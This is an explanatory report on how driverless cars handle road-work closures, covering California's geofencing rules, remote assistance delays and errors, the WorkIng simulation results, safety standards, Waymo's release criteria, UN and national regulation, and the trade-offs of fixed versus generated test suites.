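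Cameras on other vehicles could provide a more independent check. Bentley Systems, a software company, told ITE that it finds lane closures in dashcam images and has pilot projects with the transport departments of New Mexico and North Carolina. It collects these images at the places and times a customer requests, so it is better at checking a known work zone than at finding an unexpected one.

A company can also close an area to its own fleet, as Waymo did with its weather limits after the San Antonio flood. Since July 2026, local emergency officials in California have been able to require this by sending a "geofencing" message that marks an area on a map. Under the state DMV's rules, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and no other driverless cars may enter while the incident lasts.

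The DMV gives the company two minutes to order the area cleared, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes the rule as a duty to clear the area in that time. A car at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could drive into the hazard before the order arrives. A car already inside the area also has to find a safe way out, perhaps past the hazard.

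The rule would have been useful in March 2023, when Cruise cars drove through caution tape and into fallen wires. Firefighters could have closed the surrounding blocks to the fleet as soon as they arrived. The rule would not suit the wet concrete on Golden Gate Avenue well, because planned paving is not an emergency and a paving crew has no power to send the message. A burst water main might qualify, but the closure would work only after an official had heard about it and drawn the area correctly.

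### What remote staff can do

Remote assistance is the last of these safeguards because it usually begins when the car is already unsure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's staff answer specific questions from a car rather than watching it continuously, and that the car's software can reject their advice. Some US staff could also move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo had done this only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies.

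The extra remote assistance in Waymo's June recall remedy is of limited use when a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one and enters it, because nothing prompts the car to request help.

The connection delay is short compared with the time a remote assistant may need to study the scene. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. At the longer delay, a question and its answer spend half a second in transit, during which a car at 65 mph travels 15 metres. If the assistant needs ten seconds to study the scene, the car travels another 290 metres. Remote advice therefore works best for a car that has stopped or can slow down a lot, which is much easier on a city street than on a freeway.

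Some of the seven companies, including Aurora and Tesla, gave Markey's office no figures for delay. Among those that did, average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that nobody has established how much delay is acceptable when remote staff only advise the car. None of the seven disclosed how often its cars ask for help, which would be more informative than the delay figures.

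Staffing becomes a problem when many cars need help at once, which is likely because they share software. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 1,000 cars request help at the same moment and each request takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about seven minutes.

A power cut in December 2025 switched off San Francisco's traffic lights. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 Waymo stops of two minutes or more during the outage. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

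### Wrong answers and lost connections

Remote advice can also cause a safely stopped car to make a dangerous manoeuvre. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that six vehicles passed the bus in total and that nobody crashed.

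Markey's report criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, who need only a local driving licence. It raises the delay and the agent's licence as possible factors in this case, but the agent was in Michigan, so neither is a likely explanation.

All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Software can reject an answer that contradicts something it has detected with high confidence, such as a person standing in the lane. But the car asked about the bus because its software had low confidence, and the protection is weakest in such cases. The same could happen at a fresh slab. If the car asks whether the lane ahead is clear, the agent may look at camera images in which wet concrete resembles wet road, and say yes. The agent would be more likely to notice the work if the car asked why there are cones beside the lane.

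When the connection fails or becomes too slow, several companies' cars try to stop safely, typically at the side of the road. Roadworks may have removed the shoulder, so a car might have to stop in the only open lane. If a mobile network failed, many cars could also stop at once, and the staff could not help any of them.

California's new rules will provide some of the missing figures. Companies must report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted and what staff did to move the car. The definition covers only cars that a person had to retrieve or drive away, so a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then continues on remote advice would not count.

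Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, argues that regulators should judge the car and its remote staff as a single system (Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). The Austin case supports this, because the car stopped correctly and drove on only after the agent gave it a wrong answer.

### Should a car depend on closure data?

After Waymo's spring incidents, experts quoted by ABC7 Los Angeles called for better data sharing between cars and state agencies. One of them, Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, said that agencies working on highways already feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. There is a strong case for improving those feeds for planned freeway work, because an agency may know about a ramp closure days before any sensor could detect it, and the same data can warn human drivers.

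The opposing view is that a driverless car must cope with roadworks that appear on no feed. An emergency repair may begin before anyone has time to publish it. Coverage is also thinnest on local streets, like the one where the Cruise car sank. Wisconsin's feed left out local streets, and the state has won a federal grant to add them using connected equipment. But a small crew pouring concrete behind a few cones may have no arrow board to connect.

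The two views are compatible as long as the data only ever make the car more careful. Suppose a car recognises 99% of closures by itself, and a feed gives it timely warning of 60% of them. It would then enter 0.4% of closures instead of 1%, if its own errors are no more common at the closures the feed misses. But if engineers relied on the feed and let the car's own recognition slip to 95%, it would enter 2%, twice as many as the original car would with no feed. A company can check for this by testing its cars on closures deliberately left out of their data.

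## Tests and safety arguments before release

The safest time to test a car on unlisted closures is before the company releases new software to the whole fleet.

### From recorded drives to a limited release

When engineers change a planner, for example to give closed lanes more weight, the new version typically goes through five stages: replayed recordings, simulation, a test track, public roads with a trained driver, and a limited release without a driver.

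In a replay, the new software processes sensor data from earlier drives. If a car once drove between cones into a closed area, engineers can check whether the new version detects the cones and plans a path that stays out. The test is open-loop, meaning that no car follows the planned path. Engineers can replay an encounter with wet concrete only if a car has recorded one. Cruise presumably had a recording from Golden Gate Avenue, but its competitors did not.

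Engineers can run closed-loop tests in a simulator. They can rebuild the May closure, widen a gap between two cones, hide the sign behind a truck and run thousands of variations. The reliability of the results depends on how realistic the simulated sensors and traffic are.

Track tests use a car's real sensors, tyres and brakes, with dummies in place of workers. Engineers could pour a concrete slab across a closed lane and fail the car if it crosses a line just short of the slab. Concrete sets within hours, which limits the number of runs with a wet slab, but engineers could still use the hardened slab for comparison.

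Testing on public roads exposes the car to closures that no test engineer designed. A trained driver takes over if the car heads for the cones. This protects the workers, but it leaves engineers not knowing whether the car would have corrected itself, so they simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

In a limited release, only part of the fleet runs the new version without a driver. If ten cars reach a misleading closure and only one has the new software, a fault in that software puts one car in the closed lane instead of ten. A limited release can reveal such a fault only if the cars with the new software meet the relevant hazard. Waymo installed its June repair over 13 days, but its cars began returning to freeways on the ninth day, so most of the rollout could reveal little about freeway closures.

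### Twenty-four simulated work zones

Xie and colleagues built the simulated half of WorkIng in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They based its six layouts on US federal guidance: one closed lane, several closed lanes, half the road closed with oncoming traffic beside the car, work in the middle of the road, a sideways lane shift, and work on the shoulder. Each layout has one version in which the car has a clear view and another in which a vehicle directly ahead hides the signs and barriers. Each version also has a mirror image, which makes 24 scenarios.

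A setting switches the signs, barriers and lane markings between six sets of rules, for Australia, China, the Nordic countries, the United States, the German-speaking countries and most of the rest of Europe. Under the Chinese rules, temporary warning signs are yellow triangles. The researchers generated 312 work-zone drives and 174 ordinary highway drives, and kept one simulated town out of the training data.

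They then tested whether this material helps a detector on the real German motorway. The table gives average precision from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Lidar, day | Lidar, night | Camera, day | Camera, night | Both, day | Both, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drives only | 13 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| Real work zone and ordinary roads | 78 | 83 | 37 | 40 | 79 | 82 |
| Real data and simulated drives | 79 | 86 | 41 | 44 | 83 | 88 |

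The simulation-trained lidar detector scored 97 in the simulator but only 13 on the real motorway by day. The simulator has no trailers, one of the seven classes in the daytime score, but that explains at most 14 points of the difference. A high score in simulation is therefore weak evidence of performance on real roads unless someone has checked how closely simulated and real results agree.

Adding the simulated drives to real data raised every score by one to six points. The gain could differ on roads other than this one motorway. Xie and colleagues did not test whether signs from the matching country help more than foreign ones, so the value of the six rule sets is unproven.

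### Planned paths and collisions

The same researchers trained two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, and compared their paths with the human driver's on the real motorway. They averaged the path error over points half a second, one second and two seconds ahead. The collision rate is the share of frames in which the planned path would hit any labelled object, including barriers and cones.

| Planner and training data | Path error, day | Collisions, day | Path error, night | Collisions, night |
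|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, real | 0.74 m | 2.14% | 0.90 m | 2.19% |
| UniAD, simulated | 7.57 m | 6.98% | 8.13 m | 5.51% |
| UniAD, real and simulated | 0.66 m | 1.17% | 0.84 m | 1.65% |
| VAD, real | 0.62 m | 1.87% | 0.94 m | 2.16% |
| VAD, simulated | 8.32 m | 6.78% | 9.33 m | 5.82% |
| VAD, real and simulated | 0.53 m | 1.09% | 0.83 m | 1.78% |

Adding simulated drives to the real ones cut collisions by 18% to 45%, but path error by only 7% to 15%. Simulated data may help most in rare situations where a small change of path determines whether the car hits a barrier.

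Most of the collisions came at the far end of the planned path. With real training data, VAD's daytime collision rate was 0.14% half a second ahead and 5.13% two seconds ahead. A planner constantly updates its path, so it may correct many of these errors in time. But two seconds covers only 37 metres at about 67 km/h, the daytime speed of the researchers' car. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, the car would need about 35 metres to stop on a dry road and 53 on a wet one. A path could be free of collisions for two seconds and still take the car too close to a slab of wet concrete to stop.

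The researchers also tested two planners trained only in simulation, UniAD and VAD, on 85 simulated routes, 48 of them through work zones. Although both had trained in the simulator used for the test, UniAD completed only 80% of the route on average and VAD 76%. UniAD committed more infractions, so the overall scores were almost equal, at 0.63 for UniAD and 0.65 for VAD out of 1. With a single run of each, that difference is too small to rank them.

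### Can a simulator reproduce wet concrete?

WorkIng's catalogue includes 44 variations of barrier and 30 of debris, but no wet concrete or soft ground. Its 24 scenarios can test whether a car stays behind the cones around a wet slab, but not what it does if a cone is missing and the slab is the only clue.

The slab's softness is the easier part to add to a simulation. Driving simulators usually treat the ground as rigid, so a simulated car would roll across fresh concrete without sinking. This hardly matters for a release test, because engineers can draw a boundary around the slab and count any wheel inside it as a failure. They would need to model sinking wheels only to study what happens next, such as whether a car with one wheel in the concrete could reverse out.

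The slab's appearance is harder to simulate, because it has to match the colour and shine of real concrete in different light and change as water rises and dries. Simulated data from the other sensors has to be realistic too. A simple simulated lidar traces a straight ray and records the first surface it meets, so it returns points from standing water where a real lidar would often leave a gap.

To check whether simulated wet concrete is realistic enough, testers can record real slabs, rebuild the same scenes in the simulator and compare the network's output on the two. People can't judge this by eye, because a network may react to differences they overlook. If the network gives the real slab a 90% probability of being road and the simulated one only 40%, the simulated test is too easy. No such comparison for wet concrete seems to be public.

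### What the safety standards ask for

Three documents shape how companies argue that an automated car is safe, but none sets a pass mark for detecting cones or staying out of closed lanes.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, it applies when a camera works but its software labels wet concrete as road. Engineers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such errors, such as low sun behind a row of cones, and sort scenarios into four groups. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers equipment faults such as a failed camera.

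| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A standard row of cones that the car has passed in many tests | A type of ramp-closure sign that the car has driven past |
| **Unknown** | An odd layout that nobody has tested, which the car would handle | An odd layout that nobody has tested, which the car would drive into |

Engineers try to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. They search for unknown ones through varied testing and road driving, then change the software or restrict where the car may drive. Waymo's Phoenix closures probably became a known unsafe scenario in April 2026, but on public roads.

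UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the company has to address each item or explain why it was left out. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements that would show after release if a claim in the argument was wrong. For construction zones, a suitable measurement would be the number of times cars enter a closed area, divided by the number of closures they pass.

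ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, with an emphasis on data. Engineers have to specify what the training and test data should contain, check that they contain it, and keep the training data separate from the test data. If fresh concrete is a foreseeable hazard, the specification should call for correctly labelled pictures of it by day and night, at useful distances. If the dataset had none, engineers would document the gap during the check rather than discover it after an incident.

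### Arguing that a car will not enter a closed lane

No one can prove that a car will never enter a closed lane. A usable safety claim would state a maximum entry rate per closure for specific types of road and weather. The argument for that claim has several parts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Part of the argument | Evidence needed | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows what kinds of closure its cars will meet | Road agencies' plans, local rules, recordings from each city | A crew improvises a layout |
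| The car recognises them in time | Success rates by type of closure, distance, light and city | The test closures resemble the training data too closely |
| The planner stays out of the lane | Simulation and track tests with a truck drifting towards the car | The simulated truck is too predictable |
| Maps and remote staff do not send the car in | Tests with outdated maps and wrong answers | Staff misread the same unclear images |
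| The company notices any entry quickly | Drills and records of past responses | A car that has not recognised the closure raises no alarm |

The first part is probably the weakest, because it limits what the tests in the second can show. Let u be the share of real closures of a kind that the company never tested, k the entry rate at tested kinds and h the rate at untested ones. The overall entry rate is

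r = (1 − u)k + uh.

Suppose tests indicate that a car enters one in 1,000 familiar closures, but 2% of real closures are unfamiliar and the car enters half of those. Familiar closures then add about 0.1% to the overall entry rate and unfamiliar ones add 1%, for a total of about 1.1%. Making the car ten times better at familiar closures would lower the total only to about 1.0%, while halving the share of unfamiliar closures would lower it to about 0.6%. Searching for new layouts would therefore help much more than running more tests of the same kind.

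These figures are invented, and a company would struggle to estimate u because it has not seen the closures involved. It can track how often its cars still encounter new kinds of closure. If that rate falls as the fleet grows, this suggests that few new kinds remain, at least until the company enters a new city or an agency changes its equipment.

### How Waymo decides that a version is ready

Waymo has published the most detailed account of a release decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that the company applies to each candidate version. They include cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, improper stops, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and monitoring after release.

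Some of Waymo's release criteria could miss a car entering a closed lane. The collision-avoidance tests use conflicts started by other road users, so they could leave out a car that drives past stationary cones. The predicted collision rate may hardly change if the closed lane is empty. The most relevant criterion is compliance with the rules of the road, which Waymo judges against a target such as a success rate per encounter. Waymo may measure this rate for lane closures, but outsiders do not have the figure.

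The criterion on improper stops can conflict with the one on traffic rules, so Waymo has to weigh them against each other. The first covers cars that stop or slow needlessly near fast roads. A version that braked for every loose cone on a freeway would do better on traffic rules but worse on improper stops.

Each criterion has an owner, who reports on the candidate version. A committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides whether to release the version. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a poor result. It can release a version with conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage, a slower rollout or fewer miles in a city with less familiar weather.

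Favarò and colleagues did not publish the targets. They write that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. No criterion automatically blocks a release, although single events have blocked releases in the past. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) defends this approach by arguing that no single metric or method can evaluate a driverless car. That argument is reasonable for the car as a whole, but the approach means a good collision record could outweigh a poor result on closures.

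The software involved in the 2026 freeway entries had presumably passed Waymo's release process, so the entries are a practical test of that process. The software may have met a target that was too loose, Waymo's test closures may have differed too much from the real ones, or Waymo may have had no separate target for closures. The published criteria are consistent with all three explanations.

California has demanded proof before Waymo returns to freeways, and Philip Koopman thinks regulators should judge a car and its remote staff together. Both positions amount to outside criticism of this approach. Four of the twelve criteria cover operations, including remote assistance, but Favarò and colleagues give no combined success rate for a car and the person advising it. The reviewers described in the paper, including those who check the safety case independently of the engineers, all appear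 to work for Waymo. They can see confidential data that an outsider might never get, but they answer to the company whose product they are assessing.

### Who has to be convinced

| Place | Who decides before release | Main evidence | Separate work-zone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | Test miles, description of the safety case, company's certification | None apparent |
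| United States, federal | The company certifies its own vehicles | Compliance with vehicle safety standards | None yet |
| Countries using the new UN regulation | A national approval authority | Audit, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | None mentioned in summaries of the rules |
| China | National authorities, under standards still in draft in June 2026 | More detailed rules based on the UN's | Not settled |

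In California, a company must drive at least 100,000 test miles, 50,000 with a driver and 50,000 without, before it can run a commercial driverless car service, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. To change certain terms of its permit, a company must drive at least another 25,000 miles, according to the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

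Such distances reveal little about rare failures. In spring 2026 Waymo disclosed about one entry into a closed freeway lane per 1.7 million miles driven on all roads. At that rate, a car would have about a 6% chance of at least one entry in 100,000 miles. Testing mainly on freeways would raise the chance, but the rule does not set a minimum number of closures that the car must encounter.

The safety case could fill that gap. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it in language close to that of the standards. The definition requires evidence on the safety of the intended function and of AI, and suggests that companies explain how their tests cover "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". The DMV receives a description of the safety case and may consult outside experts. The company itself certifies that, based on its tests, it is satisfied the cars are safe.

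The permit also depends on the conditions the company declares its cars can handle. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reproduces the declaration that the California DMV approved in November 2025. It covers freeways, all speed limits and all rain and fog, and rules out driverless operation only in widespread snow or ice. It makes no exception for roadworks, so the declared conditions included closed lanes. After release, the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions instead of withdrawing the whole permit.

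In the US, companies can release driving software without federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags but not whether a car recognises a closed lane. NHTSA mostly acts after release, through investigations and recalls, though the work-zone tests it is now developing could change that.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. The first is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as Japan, the UK and EU members. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185. The second is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries with different systems, such as the United States and China. A country that votes for a global regulation has to consider it under its own procedures but does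 not have to adopt it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, both rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that there is no "single, bright-line performance metric". WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. If a car's declared conditions include roadworks, the manufacturer would therefore have to defend how the car handles them, but could choose much of the evidence.

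UN News (2026) reports that the rules also require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) describes a June proposal that manufacturers document each simulator's scope and limits. For a simulator like WorkIng's, those limits should include wet concrete.

WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more likely for Regulation 185, because new UN regulations of this type usually take at least six months to come into force. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology. A follow-up group is due to meet for the first time in The Hague from 7 to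 11 December 2026. Its agenda includes the subject of ISO 21448, comparisons with a competent driver, and end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China led the drafting of the global regulation's core contents. China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The standards could include a work-zone test, but the announcement does not mention one. They will also include user training, which would matter more for cars like the Xiaomi in Anhui than for robotaxis.

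### Does a fixed list of tests invite tuning?

A regulator could publish a list of work-zone tests that every car must pass. Every company would face the same tests, the public could compare results, and small developers would know what their cars had to handle. A safety case provides these benefits less directly, because each company chooses its own evidence and a regulator needs expertise to find weaknesses in it.

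The objection to a list of official tests is that companies will design their software to pass them. Volkswagen did this deliberately by programming its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Driving software can also become fitted to a test unintentionally. Suppose every version of a car's software fails one closure in ten, and the official test has 24 closures. Each version has an 8% chance of passing them all. If engineers try 20 versions whose errors are independent and submit the best, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes, but that version would still fail one in ten closures on the road.

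Testing the chosen version on 24 closures that the company has never seen would expose it 92% of the time. This is the argument for hidden tests, but they become less useful with repeated use. The company learns something from every result, and after enough attempts its engineers can tune the software to tests they have never seen. Secrecy also makes failures harder to fix, because an engineer who learns only that the car failed test 17 cannot tell whether it missed the cones or misjudged a truck.

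Newly generated scenarios avoid some of this. Engineers can place WorkIng's layouts on almost any simulated road. The 24 scenarios and six rule sets give 144 combinations, and adding five cone spacings, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather would bring the total to 8,640. A regulator could draw a new sample for each test and publish it afterwards so that engineers could study the failures.

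Software can become tuned to a scene generator too, if every scene uses the same few cone models. Some generated closures may be impossible to pass or unlike anything a crew would build, so someone has to check that a competent driver could handle them. A generator can also only recombine what its makers put in, however many scenes it produces. A short public list of test scenes could set the minimum, with generated scenes to catch software tuned to that list. A few track tests could cover hazards that simulators reproduce badly, starting with a freshly poured slab and a missing cone.
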